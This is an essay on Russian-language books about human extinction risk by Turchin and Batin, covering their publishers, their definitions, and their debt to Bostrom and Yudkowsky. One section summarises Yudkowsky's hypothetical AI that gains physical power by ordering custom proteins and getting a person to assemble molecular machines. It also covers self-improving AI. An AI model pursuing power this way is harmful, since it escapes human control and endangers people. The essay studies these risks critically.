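# Russian-language books on human extinction risks, 2007 to 2015

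## The books, their authors and their publishers

Between 2007 and 2015, a few Russian authors wrote books about how humanity might die out in the twenty-first century. Alexey Turchin wrote two of them alone. *Война и ещё 25 сценариев конца света* (*War and 25 More Scenarios of the End of the World*, 2008) is a popular book, and *Структура глобальной катастрофы* (*Structure of the Global Catastrophe: Risks of Human Extinction in the XXI Century*, 2008) is closer to a scholarly monograph. He and Mikhail Batin then wrote *Футурология. XXI век: бессмертие или глобальная катастрофа?* (*Futurology. XXI Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe*, 2012).

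All three are extinction-risk surveys. Such a survey starts from one outcome, the death of every human being, and works back to its possible causes. It draws these from fields that rarely overlap, such as geology, virology, weapons physics and computer science, and examines whether each could kill everyone or only a great many people. Books on disasters usually start from a kind of event, such as earthquakes or epidemics, and cover its history, its victims and the means of protection. They rarely discuss whether the event could wipe out humanity, since none has done so yet. Books on war also tend to assume survivors, because winning, losing and negotiating all require them. In an extinction-risk survey, nuclear war is one entry in a list, and the difficult question is whether people far from the targets would live through the aftermath. Turchin's first title presents war as one of twenty-six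 scenarios.

Completeness matters more here than in most kinds of book, since a single overlooked mechanism would be enough to cause extinction. Turchin gave an example in a later post on the internet forum LessWrong, *A Map: Typology of Human Extinction Risks*. In 2008 he took the manuscript of *Structure* to a geologist named Aranovich, a family friend, for review. They discussed a proposal to send scientific instruments to the Earth's core inside a mass of molten iron that would melt its way down. Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astronomer, had objected that the channel behind the probe might let gas and rock escape from the core under pressure, like a giant volcanic eruption, and kill all life. Aranovich answered that his own institute had designed a simpler and cheaper probe, though nobody had the money to build it.

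Turchin was surprised by how easily he had come upon this. A friend with no connection to the study of extinction knew of a possible cause of extinction and had not fully recognised it as one. Turchin wondered how many more scientists in other specialities might know about. One anecdote is weak evidence for an answer, and Turchin offers no calculation showing that the probe would do what Ćirković feared. But the story gives a fair idea of how he worked. He liked exhaustive lists, and his list of extinction risks soon reached about a hundred items, though he admitted that not all of them were really dangerous.

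A reader of that post objected that Turchin had confused human extinction with the collapse of civilisation, and had included things that merely sound bad, such as fascism. Turchin replied that he meant to show only extinction risks, but that collapse and dangerous ideologies make extinction more probable. He offered to move them to a separate line as "second level risks". This seems reasonable, but if an author includes whatever raises the chance of extinction, most of the contents of an ordinary book on disasters can qualify as contributing causes.

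### Three terms

In *Futurology*, a global catastrophe is an event that kills all of humanity. Many authors who write in English use the phrase for much less severe events. Bostrom and Cirkovic, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), a collection by 25 experts, apply it to anything that could cause death and destruction on a global scale, including past wars and plagues. Humanity has already been through more than one global catastrophe in their sense, but none in the sense used in *Futurology*. The claim that "a global catastrophe is likely this century" is therefore far stronger in the Russian book than in the Oxford one.

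"Existential risk" is a term from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It covers any risk that would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction normally falls under this definition. So does a permanent worldwide tyranny, even if billions of people live under it, though that is not a global catastrophe as *Futurology* defines the term. Conversely, if every human died and machines built by humans went on to create a flourishing civilisation, Turchin and Batin's definition would plainly apply. Bostrom's arguably would not, because intelligent life from Earth would have continued and might have lost none of its potential.

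Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. Anyone who hopes to live for centuries has a personal stake in whether the world survives this one, which a person who expects to die at eighty lacks. In *Futurology*, Batin and Turchin present physical immortality and global catastrophe as the main dilemma created by rapid technological progress, and hold that the choice between them might come this century. By physical immortality they mean a person's unlimited existence together with the realisation of that person's interests.

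### The authors, and an article of 2007

The jacket of *Futurology* introduces Turchin as the Russian Transhumanist Movement's expert on global risks and Batin as the founder of the Science for Life Extension foundation. These roles match the two subjects in the book's subtitle, catastrophe and immortality. Neither role is an academic post. Both men were advocates, and their organisations existed to promote a cause, which bears on how to read the books.

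Turchin published in an academic setting before any of the books came out. He signed an English article, *Why antropic principle stops to defend us*, as a member of the Russian Transhumanist Movement, and noted in it that an earlier Russian version had appeared in 2007. That version took up 27 pages of volume 31 of the works of the Institute of System Analysis of the Russian Academy of Sciences, a volume on managing risk and safety. It is his earliest dated piece that leads towards the books.

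The argument of the English version starts from an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only surviving observers can look back and count past disasters. The Earth's history contains no event that wiped out our ancestors, but we would find none however often such events struck planets like ours, because the planets where they happened would have no observers. Their absence from our past is therefore weak evidence that the future will be safe, and people who rely on it will underestimate the rate of future natural disasters. The title refers to this in rather rough English. According to the anthropic principle, observers can only find themselves where conditions have allowed observers to arise. Their past must therefore have been survivable, but this doesn't guarantee that they will survive in future.

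Turchin regarded his second step as the more important. If intelligent life is very rare, the conditions that produced it on Earth may be close to the limits of their stability, and a small human disturbance could then set off a catastrophic process in this century. But intelligent life could also be rare because the first cell was improbable, even if the environment is robust. If the step holds, natural and man-made disasters are no longer separate subjects, because people could trigger a natural one, and an author has a reason to treat both in one book.

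### "Dialogues about the Future"

Turchin's *Structure* came out in a series called "Dialogues about the Future" («Диалоги о будущем»). The series belonged, unexpectedly, to the Centre for Civilizational and Regional Studies at the Institute for African Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Its editors were I. V. Sledzevsky and Valeria Pride (spelled "Prajd" in some English records), a leading figure in the Russian Transhumanist Movement.

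In 2008 Pride and Korotayev edited another volume in the same series as *Structure*, *Новые технологии и продолжение эволюции человека?* (*New Technologies and the Continuation of Human Evolution?*, subtitled *The Transhumanist Project of the Future*), which collects papers from a scholarly discussion. Andrey Korotayev is an anthropologist and historian. Medvedev (2009) reviewed the volume in "Технологические перспективы" ("Technological Prospects"), for a journal of historical psychology and sociology. The first part contains the papers and the second the debate that followed. The third is an appendix with articles by British scholars, recently published in Oxford and not previously available in Russian, and an essay by the philosopher I. M. Shishkin on trends in Russian thought. The subjects range from life extension and its social consequences to globalisation, demography and the role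 of intellect in social evolution. Medvedev does not mention extinction among them, so *Structure* was probably the first book in the series devoted to it.

Medvedev's review was friendly, and he welcomed the new volume for taking up forecasting again. He had worked on the management of science and technology in the 1970s and 1980s, and he recalled an earlier period of euphoria, when people believed that enough money would solve any problem, and the disappointment that set in at the end of the 1970s. In the 1990s, he wrote, the number of Russian publications in his field fell sharply as economists turned to the market transition and the world economy. He found some of the volume's conclusions declaratory, which he attributed to the format. He also noted that its authors all represented one current, transhumanism, which could be regarded as a scientific school or as a social movement, and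 Turchin's books can be regarded in the same two ways.

He also had trouble saying what field the collection belonged to, as librarians seem to have had. A book catalogue on a Moscow State University server lists the Pride and Korotayev volume under technology and *War and 25 Scenarios* under history, sociology, politics and ethnography.

### Dates, editions and readers

*War and 25 Scenarios* presents no difficulty. Evropa, a Moscow publisher known for political books, issued it in 2008.

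*Structure* is harder to date. The Future of Humanity Institute listed it in more than one form, partly because its director, Nick Bostrom, wrote a short foreword to it. One entry for the foreword, Bostrom (2008), *Parenthetical Word*, describes *Structure* as an online book and the second volume of "Dialogues about the Future". The foreword's odd title is almost certainly a mistranslation, because the Russian *вводное слово* means an opening address but is also the grammatical term for a parenthesis. Another entry lists *Structure* as a 2008 book from Lulu, a print-on-demand self-publishing company. A second record of the foreword also places it in the series volume but links to the same Amazon page as the Lulu entry, so the institute evidently treated the series volume and the Lulu book as one work. Later citations give a Moscow edition from URSS, an academic publisher, dated 2010.

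The simplest explanation is that Turchin circulated the text online in 2008, the Lulu copy took the text's date, and URSS printed the book two years later. The institute posted one of its entries only in December 2015, so that entry is weak evidence for events in 2008, but Turchin's recollection of showing Aranovich the manuscript that year also supports this account. *Structure* and *War and 25 Scenarios* therefore date from the same period, and the gap between 2008 and 2010 on their title pages is little evidence of which he wrote first.

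*Futurology* is dated 2012 in some places and 2013 in others. Publishers often put the following year on books printed late in the year, which may explain the two dates. A circulating electronic copy lists two publishers, but later citations give only BINOM, a Moscow publisher of textbooks and science books. Batin is the first author in one listing and Turchin in others.

| Book | Publisher and year | Length and format | ISBN |
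|---|---|---|---|
| *War and 25 Scenarios* | Evropa, 2008 | 320 pages, paperback | 978-5-9739-0163-9 |
| *Structure* | Online, 2008; Lulu, listed as 2008; URSS, cited as 2010 | – | 1446141179 (Lulu) |
| *Futurology* | BINOM, 2012 or 2013 | 263 pages, hardcover, 215 × 290 mm | 978-5-9963-1019-7 |
| *New Technologies and the Continuation of Human Evolution?* | LKI, an imprint of URSS, 2008 | 320 pages, hardcover | 978-5-382-00795-3 |

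*Structure* best fits the term "monograph", because it appeared in an academic series and later with an academic publisher. But anyone can publish through Lulu, and a co-editor of the series belonged to the author's own movement, which makes the series weaker evidence of independent scrutiny than one edited by outsiders. The Pride and Korotayev volume is a scholarly collection, and Medvedev expected students and specialists from many fields to read it.

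*War and 25 Scenarios* is meant for the general public, as its title and paperback covers suggest. So is *Futurology*, a large-format hardcover listed simply as non-fiction on its English-language book page. Batin and Turchin describe futurology as the study of how probable various futures are, judged from historical patterns, social trends and technological advances, but their stated purpose is to move the reader to act. They hold each person responsible for which future comes about, and they offer practical steps for living longer and preventing a global catastrophe.

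In 2013 the Moscow publisher MBA released *Нелинейное будущее* (*Nonlinear Future*), a scholarly work by Akop Nazaretyan, who takes a quite different approach to the century's dangers.

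## English-language sources and their Russian translations

Many of the ideas in Turchin's books first appeared in English, and he translated some of the sources himself. The most important ideas came from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which proposed a definition and a classification of the ways humanity might lose its future. *Futurology* names the paper as a basic work. Turchin signed the Russian translation, which appeared under the heading "Philosophy and synergetics" on a website dedicated to Sergei Kurdyumov, a mathematician who had directed the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. Synergetics is the usual Russian name for the study of self-organisation, or how order arises and breaks down in systems with many interacting parts. Turchin may well have made the undated translation around the time of his first article on extinction, in 2007, but this is only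 a guess.

### Bostrom's paper of 2002

Bostrom was then in the philosophy department at Yale. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, his online announcement of the paper, he described it as an expanded version of a talk he had given at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology. He wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute. He also claimed that existential risks share features that make ordinary risk management unworkable. People learn to manage most dangers by trial and error, as when builders change their methods after a city burns down. Nobody can learn from an event that leaves no survivors, so the precautions have to come first.

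Bostrom sorted dangers by scope and intensity to separate existential risks from lesser ones. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity is either endurable or terminal. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk has to be both global and terminal. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this definition is needlessly strict, because it puts mass suffering worldwide in a lesser category whenever humanity survives. The objection is fair if people use the classification to decide what deserves their attention. But Bostrom had a good reason for a separate category, because the usual ways of learning from disasters fail only when there is no recovery.

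Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The same four words appear in the title of John Earman's book on singularities in spacetime, which Bostrom cites.

A bang is a sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that ends intelligent life that originated on Earth. Bostrom's examples include nuclear war, an engineered virus, the misuse of nanotechnology, a badly programmed superintelligence and an asteroid impact. In a crunch, people survive but permanently lose the chance to develop beyond their present condition into what Bostrom calls posthumanity. They might use up the resources that technical progress needs, or a world government might stop that progress for good. A shriek leads to posthumanity, but only to a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. For instance, a human mind copied into a computer might improve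 itself until it could impose its aims on everyone else. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation might do well at first but slowly evolve away from everything people value.

Of Bostrom's classes, only the "bang" fits the main subject of the Russian books, the death of every human being, and Turchin's wording brought the paper closer to that subject. Bostrom's subtitle is "Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards", and the related hazards include outcomes in which people survive. The title of Turchin's version means "Threats to the Existence of Humanity: An Analysis of Extinction Scenarios", which omits the related hazards. The class names also became somewhat less vivid. "Crunch" became *сужение*, a narrowing, and "shriek" became *скрип*, which is closer to a creak.

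Turchin usually called existential risks *риски существованию*, "risks to existence". But in one note he used *глобальная катастрофа*, "global catastrophe", for a shriek, a type of existential risk in Bostrom's scheme. He seems to have treated the two terms as near equivalents. This may help explain the strong meaning of "global catastrophe" in *Futurology*, though a single note is weak evidence.

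Bostrom also says in the note that if a good posthuman future should include a large share of the people alive today, then the present death rate, which he puts at 150,000 people a day, is part of a catastrophe already under way. This is very close to the idea behind *Futurology*, which treats ordinary death and human extinction as two threats to the same future. Batin and Turchin made this idea half of their book, whereas Bostrom offered it only as a consequence of a view that readers might or might not hold.

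*The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom, 2011) later gave an improved classification with four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. *War and 25 Scenarios* and *Structure* were published too early to use it.

### The reading list that came with it

Turchin reproduced all 104 of Bostrom's references. None is in Russian, and nearly all are in English. Many include web addresses, so a Russian who read English and had an internet connection could have used the list as a guide to the whole field. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote fifteen of the works, and the economist Robin Hanson has eight. Eric Drexler and Robert Freitas, who wrote on nanotechnology, and the roboticist Hans Moravec have three each.

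A count of the entries by subject, judged mainly from their titles, shows where this literature was strong.

| Subject | Entries out of 104 |
|---|---|
| How people misjudge risks and themselves | 16 |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 12 |
| Machine intelligence and the copying of minds into computers | 11 |
| Accidents in particle physics and the decay of the vacuum | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 3 |
| Asteroids and comets | 2 |
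| Engineered viruses | 2 |

The three entries on nuclear war are Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. The two on viruses concern the same experiment, in which Jackson and colleagues added a mouse gene for an immune-system protein to the mousepox virus and found that the altered virus could overcome the genetic resistance of mice. No title deals with climate change or natural epidemics. Bostrom discusses several of these dangers in the paper, so the counts reflect what he read more than what he thought. An author who relied on this list would still have learned far more about robots and molecular machines than about nuclear weapons or diseases, probably because the paper originated at a Foresight gathering.

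The works on technology belong to a small and fairly recent literature. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described machines that build with single molecules, and Freitas tried to work out the limits on how fast such machines could consume the living world if they copied themselves. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in 1993 that the arrival of minds smarter than ours would end ordinary forecasting, an idea he called the singularity. Moravec wrote two books on how robots might overtake people. The computer scientist Bill Joy brought several of these worries to a wide readership with "Why the future doesn't need us", published in *Wired* in 2000. The list also includes an early text by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to people even as it improves itself. The main work on extinction in general is *The End of the World* (1996) by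 the philosopher John Leslie.

One of Bostrom's notes also bears on Turchin's 2007 article, in which Turchin argued that if intelligent life is very rare, the conditions that produced it on Earth may be fragile. Judging how rare it is requires knowing which steps in evolution were improbable, and Bostrom warned that a slow step is not necessarily an improbable one. His example was breathing oxygen, which became useful only once the air held a good deal of oxygen. Microbes needed hundreds of millions of years to produce enough, but they were almost certain to do so eventually. Turchin's argument therefore needs better evidence of improbability than the great age of the Earth.

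### Yudkowsky on cognitive biases

Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, California, wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Oxford collection that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited. The drafts date from 31 August 2006, nearly two years before the book came out in July 2008, so anyone in Moscow writing a book on extinction in the meantime could have worked from them.

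Yudkowsky (2006) began the first chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, by observing that few people would want to destroy the world. Even greedy companies and reckless scientists need the world to survive if they are to enjoy their profits or tenure. Anyone who does destroy the Earth will probably do so by mistake, so research on how people make mistakes is part of the study of extinction.

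The published version has sections on ten such sources of error, some of which clearly bear on extinction. People judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall examples (availability), and there are no examples of human extinction to recall. People in a group are slower to respond to an emergency than a person alone (bystander apathy), and for a global risk that group is everyone on Earth.

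The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a detailed story as more probable than a simpler one that it contains. Yudkowsky's evidence for it includes an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. Every detail an author adds makes a scenario more convincing but less likely, which is a problem throughout *War and 25 Scenarios* and any other book of scenarios.

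Scope neglect has the opposite effect: it makes very large losses feel moderate. In another experiment Yudkowsky cites, people said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were about 80, 78 and 88 dollars. If people's feelings change so little when the number of birds grows a hundredfold, they are unlikely to reflect the difference between a war that kills most people and one that kills everyone, which is the subject of an extinction-risk survey.

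Bostrom had already covered some of this ground, with sixteen references on misjudgement. Studies of overconfidence often report that most drivers think they are better than average, but he pointed out that 75 per cent of drivers may really be better than average if a few terrible ones pull the average down. He also suggested that newer studies may find the public more accurate about risks because earlier findings had taught people to correct themselves. Yudkowsky warned that anyone who knows a list of biases can find one to accuse an opponent of, and that doing so does not answer the opponent's argument. His warning applies equally to authors who want to explain why the public ignores extinction.

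### Yudkowsky on artificial intelligence

The second chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, had much less research behind it. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite as of January 2006. He considered AI the hardest global risk to discuss. Insurance-style statistics give a small yearly probability for an asteroid strike, and well-tested physical theory can rule out some accidents or put an upper limit on their probability. Neither method works for AI, and he concluded that this made the danger more worrying. The risk could certainly be larger as a result, but readers have little except the quality of his reasoning to judge it by.

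Much of that reasoning concerns anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human. Yudkowsky traced it to evolution. If an organ needs ten genes, and each gene is independently present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten. Evolution cannot build complicated machinery from genes that so rarely occur together, so such machinery has to be nearly universal within a species. Human minds are therefore much alike, and people can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works badly for a mind with a different origin. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

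He backed this up with a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could attend to many things at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which God saves people from drowning, they described a being who was in one place and did one task at a time. Another group heard the same stories about an all-seeing computer named Uncomp and made the same error to a lesser degree. People's stated beliefs about a strange mind thus do little to stop them from picturing a human one. However, the computer was imaginary, so the study does not show how engineers would treat a machine they had built.

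No general method can predict what an arbitrary computer program will do, or even tell whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they use only designs they understand. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers might instead combine methods that happened to work, end up with an intelligent program that nobody understood, and believe that it would be friendly. He held that such ignorance is not fatal as long as people recognize it.

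He described an early case of such wishful thinking, the belief that artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells and trained on examples, would turn out intelligent. He compared it to alchemy. The most capable AI systems are now based on such networks, so the hope was better founded than he allowed. But their makers still understand only part of how they work, and that lack of understanding was what he objected to.

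Yudkowsky also thought that people misjudge how much intelligence matters. They think of the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein, when they should think of the difference between a mouse and a human. Humans have no claws or armour, but their intelligence let them build tanks. To show how quickly a greater intelligence might gain physical power, he imagined one that runs a million times faster than a human brain, for which a week would last more than nineteen thousand years. It works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made proteins by post from commercial laboratories and gets a person to mix them, which produces the first simple molecular machines. He estimated that this would take about a week. He admitted that he had made the story up, and said that a cleverer mind might find a better way. By the standard of his other chapter, such a detailed story is improbable, so it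 can show only that one route to power is conceivable.

An AI that can redesign itself, with each version better at making the next, might make a sudden leap in intelligence. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies away if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average and grows if it causes slightly more, though the difference in design may be tiny.

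He also thought that a catastrophe could happen without a villain. His example was the first communists, who were idealists and did not have the example of Soviet Russia as a warning. Russian readers probably knew that history better than most buyers of the Oxford volume.

### Who translated the chapters

The history of the Russian translations is less clear for Yudkowsky than for Bostrom. The Kurdyumov site has the August 2006 draft of the AI chapter in English. Yudkowsky's institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has posted Korean and Chinese translations of the same draft. Turchin probably made the Russian versions, since he was already translating Bostrom and needed the material for his own books, but this is an inference.

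Yudkowsky's work probably did not appear in the appendix to Pride and Korotayev's 2008 volume. The appendix contained articles that had recently come out in Oxford, but Medvedev described their authors as British, and Yudkowsky is American.

Copyright would have been a small obstacle. Yudkowsky (2007) released the drafts on AI and on biases under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and distribute them unchanged if they name the author. The licence does not cover derivative works such as translations, so a Russian translator needed separate permission, but the Korean and Chinese versions suggest that the institute gave it readily.

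Bostrom's foreword to *Structure*, the "Parenthetical Word", shows that the exchange between English- and Russian-language authors went both ways. The Future of Humanity Institute's record of the foreword lists "pp. 22", which could mean 22 pages, but a single page numbered 22 is more plausible for a short foreword. By 2008, the best-known English-language author in the field knew of Turchin's book and was willing to put his name in it. However, a foreword is a recommendation and does not replace a specialist's review of the chapters on physics or biology.

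### Russian risk science

Turchin also used Russian research into large-scale dangers, which was strongest on subjects that Bostrom's reading list covered poorly. Malinetsky (2020), in an article on the mathematician Nikita Moiseev's forecasts of strategic risks, recalls the laboratories that Moiseev supervised at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in the 1980s. Their results had a wide scientific, public and political effect. The centre's best-known work was a computer simulation of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the Earth. This was much more useful than a novel or a film to an author who wanted to know whether people far from the targets would survive a nuclear war.

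Georgy Malinetsky works at the Keldysh Institute, which Kurdyumov had headed, so Turchin's translation of Bostrom appeared on a site that belonged to the same school. One of the questions at the top of the site's pages is how to manage risk. Malinetsky co-wrote *Управление риском* (*Risk Management*, 2000), a collective book that applied synergetics to disasters. An important idea in this work is that the sizes of many kinds of disaster follow a power law. Human height does not follow one, since most people are close to the average and nobody is ten times as tall. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size reduces the frequency by a fixed factor, so an enormous disaster is rare but still possible. A planner who prepares only for typical events will leave out the few that do most of the damage.

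The power law gave Russian authors a statistical reason to take extreme events seriously, which Bostrom's classification did not. But it conflicts with his claim that ordinary risk management cannot deal with extinction. A power law is based on records of past disasters, all compiled by people whose world had survived. Applying it to human extinction means extending the curve far beyond the largest recorded event, where the same causes may not operate. For dangers with no record, such as self-improving AI, there is no curve to extend. Bostrom's argument is stronger for new technologies, while the Russian method is more useful for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents that might grow.

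Synergetics also offered a way to think about turning points. At a bifurcation, a system's existing path becomes unstable and several new ones open up, so a small influence can decide which one it takes. Malinetsky (2025) argues in *Человек и мир в точке бифуркации* (*Man and the World at a Bifurcation Point*) that the world is at such a point now. He wrote both articles after Turchin's books, so they can illustrate the school's approach but cannot have been sources. His argument still resembles the dilemma that Batin and Turchin put to their readers, but they could equally have found the idea in English-language transhumanist writing, where a choice between disaster and a posthuman future was already familiar.

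## How the books define and sort extinction risks

Bostrom's paper and the Russian work on disasters gave authors many dangers to choose from, so they needed a rule for leaving some out. *Futurology* uses a strict one, counting only the death of all humanity as a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that an outcome this extreme would require events that were very improbable in the past or have never happened. A history of disasters is therefore a poor source of risks that meet this definition.

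*Extinction of the human species* gives two of the lower thresholds that English-language authors use for a "global catastrophe". Bostrom and Cirkovic propose 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population. When *Futurology* came out, there were about seven billion people, so a tenth was 700 million. Even a disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would have left 70 million people, several times the usual estimates of the population when farming began.

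To cause extinction, a disaster therefore has to kill even the people who are hardest to reach, such as those on remote islands, at polar stations or in submarines, or leave the world in a state where they cannot survive in the long term. Most familiar disasters would do neither. Long-term survival is much harder to judge than direct deaths because it depends on what survivors do over decades, and many of the difficulties in Turchin's lists come from this.

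Turchin's subtitle for *Structure*, "Risks of human extinction in the XXI century", adds a time limit. This excludes the slow brightening of the Sun, which will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but not in this century. The subtitle's Russian word for extinction, *вымирание*, also suggests a gradual dying out, and Russians use it to describe a shrinking population. The wording can therefore cover a long decline that no single event explains, whereas *Futurology* defines a catastrophe as an event.

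### Compiling the list

Turchin's 2008 conversation with the geologist Aranovich suggested a source of entries outside the English-language literature. When Aranovich described his institute's drilling device, Turchin said it would be wise never to build it, because he thought it might become a cheap doomsday weapon that could be used to blackmail the whole world. It reminded him of Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who wrote about imaginary doomsday machines to test the logic of deterrence.

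Ćirković had objected to the earlier version of the probe because it might cause an accident. Turchin added deliberate misuse, in the form of blackmail, so one device accounted for two entries in a list. The two risks share a physical mechanism but need different precautions, because better engineering might prevent the accident but would not prevent the blackmail.

Aranovich knew how the device would work and what it would cost, but his profession did not require him to ask whether it could kill everyone. Turchin asked that question but lacked the knowledge of geology. If this is common, asking specialists to name threats to humanity will miss many of them, because specialists will name the ones they already think of as threats to humanity. It would be better to ask what they are working on, and then ask whether each project could cause extinction.

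A specialist may also be untroubled by a device because he knows why the feared result would not happen, or would stay local, which an outsider can easily miss. Specialists may overlook real dangers, but an amateur who collects dangers from them will pick up false ones, as Turchin admitted he had. He could fairly reply that a false entry wastes some attention, whereas a missing one could lead to extinction. That is a good defence of a first draft but a weaker one of a finished list, since nobody can work on preventing a hundred dangers at once.

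Trying to list every risk also conflicts with caution about what to publish. When Turchin published his typology in 2015, he asked readers which risks he had missed. Anyone whose idea was too dangerous to publish could send it to him privately, and anyone who thought that even mentioning it would raise the chance of extinction could tell him only that such an idea existed. A public list compiled this way deliberately leaves out some risks, and readers cannot tell how many. Prizes he had offered earlier had helped improve a map of ways to prevent extinction, but he offered none for the typology because they might make people too creative in thinking up new risks.

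### Sorting the entries

Chapter 9 of *Futurology* divides the dangers into the risks of new technologies, natural catastrophes and unforeseeable consequences. The grouping is easy to follow, which suits a popular book, but it defines the first two groups by the source of the danger and the third by how little anyone knows about the danger beforehand. Unforeseeable consequences will usually come from technology or nature too, so the groups overlap.

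The geologist's probe could go under any of the three headings. It is a new technology, it would do its damage through a natural process, and its designers had apparently not foreseen the damage. Such cases mattered to Turchin, whose 2007 article had argued that a small human disturbance might set off a natural catastrophe. That argument has no obvious place in a chapter that separates technology from nature.

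The heading for unforeseeable consequences is also odd because it can hardly contain any entries. If an author can describe a consequence well enough to list it, someone has foreseen it. The book's definition also requires that an event would kill all of humanity, and no one can check this for an unknown event. The heading is still useful as a warning that the rest of the list is unfinished.

ÓhÉigeartaigh uses a looser division into exogenous threats, such as an asteroid impact, and anthropogenic ones, such as war or a catastrophic physics accident. The probe is clearly anthropogenic under this division, because people would set the process off, but other cases are borderline. One is the danger of finding an alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which Turchin discussed in a 2018 article. The AI would come from outside, but people would have to go looking for it.

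In *War and 25 Scenarios*, Turchin counted dangers as scenarios, or stories of how the end might come. One cause can produce several scenarios. A nuclear war, for example, might begin by accident or by design, and might kill through cold or hunger. The total of twenty-six therefore depends on how finely he divides the scenarios, and is a poor guide to how many separate dangers exist. Bostrom's four classes sort risks by outcome, which would not help in a book where every scenario ends the same way.

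By 2015 Turchin hoped that his typology would help predict new risks as well as order known ones, and he compared it to the periodic table. Its two main variables were the basic mechanism of a risk and the historical period in which the risk could occur. He also graded the entries as main, possible or hypothetical. He based the periods on the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's model of the future, in which exponential technological growth is expected to produce extremely powerful technologies by the middle of this century.

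Comparing Turchin's table to the periodic table goes too far. Dmitri Mendeleev could predict undiscovered elements from the gaps in his table, and roughly describe them from the neighbouring entries, because chemical properties recur in a regular pattern as atomic weight increases. No known law connects the mechanism of a disaster with its date in this way. An empty cell in Turchin's table may prompt a reader to ask, for instance, whether a certain kind of natural risk could arise only after people have acquired a certain technology, but it gives no reason to expect that one could.

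The columns also depend on Kurzweil's forecast being right. If technology develops more slowly than he expects, or in a different order, many entries will move. A reader who rejects his forecast can keep the mechanisms but has to redo the dates.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) applied the method to one technology, AI, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted the risks that earlier authors had identified and reported that this revealed several new ones, though sorting cannot show whether the new entries are real dangers. They also argued that different types of catastrophe dominate at different stages of AI development, which makes time a useful variable here too.

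### Causes that act together

A list makes it natural to consider each risk separately and ask whether it could kill everyone. Most of them probably could not, but a combination of disasters might, even if none would be enough alone. Turchin tried to explore this idea in *Structure* and later called it crucial. His attempts to translate the book into English did not work well, so he began turning its contents into articles.

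Combinations of disasters deserve most attention when one disaster makes another more likely or more deadly. A war can cause a famine, for example, or destroy the hospitals that would have contained an epidemic that was coming anyway. Two unrelated disasters could also happen at the same time, but if both are rare, this will be very rare.

Combinations of risks are too numerous to list exhaustively. Twenty-six scenarios form 325 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The number grows again if order matters, as it does in a chain of events, so nobody can write a chapter on each combination. Turchin once drew a causal map of all global risks, from evolution and the accumulation of human biases to the end of humanity. It had so many densely connected elements that it was hard to read, and he concluded that people understand maps of fewer than ten elements better.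 However, a small map is readable because it leaves out most of the connections that the full map was meant to show.

Turchin later sketched a chain of this kind in general terms. It begins after a catastrophe has killed most people and ended industrial production. The survivors find that they can live more easily off what the old civilisation left behind than by farming or making things. Their economy keeps shrinking because nobody replaces what people use up. People also learn few useful skills, and local warlords fight over what remains. Turchin compared this to the former Soviet Union, where the economy declined partly because selling a factory for scrap was more profitable than running it.

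Other remains are dangerous in themselves. Firearms would last for decades and be much easier to get than the means of making anything. Whatever caused the original catastrophe, such as a disease or radioactive contamination, might still be present. Turchin also worried that if 99 per cent of people died and all the dogs lived, the dogs would turn feral and eventually hunt the survivors. In these conditions people might die faster than they could raise children. The population would break up into small groups, and a hard winter or an ordinary illness could wipe out each of them.

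Every step is believable, and the chain explains how humanity could die out without any disaster that reaches everyone. Its weakness is that it would take so long. Suppose that 70 million people survive and that their number halves in every generation of 25 years. It would take about 26 generations, or 650 years, to get down to the last person. Even if nine in ten were lost each generation, it would take about two centuries. Guns, tinned food and scrap metal would run out before then, and the survivors would have to farm or starve. The chain leads to extinction only if farming fails everywhere, since a few successful villages in one river valley would be enough to prevent it.

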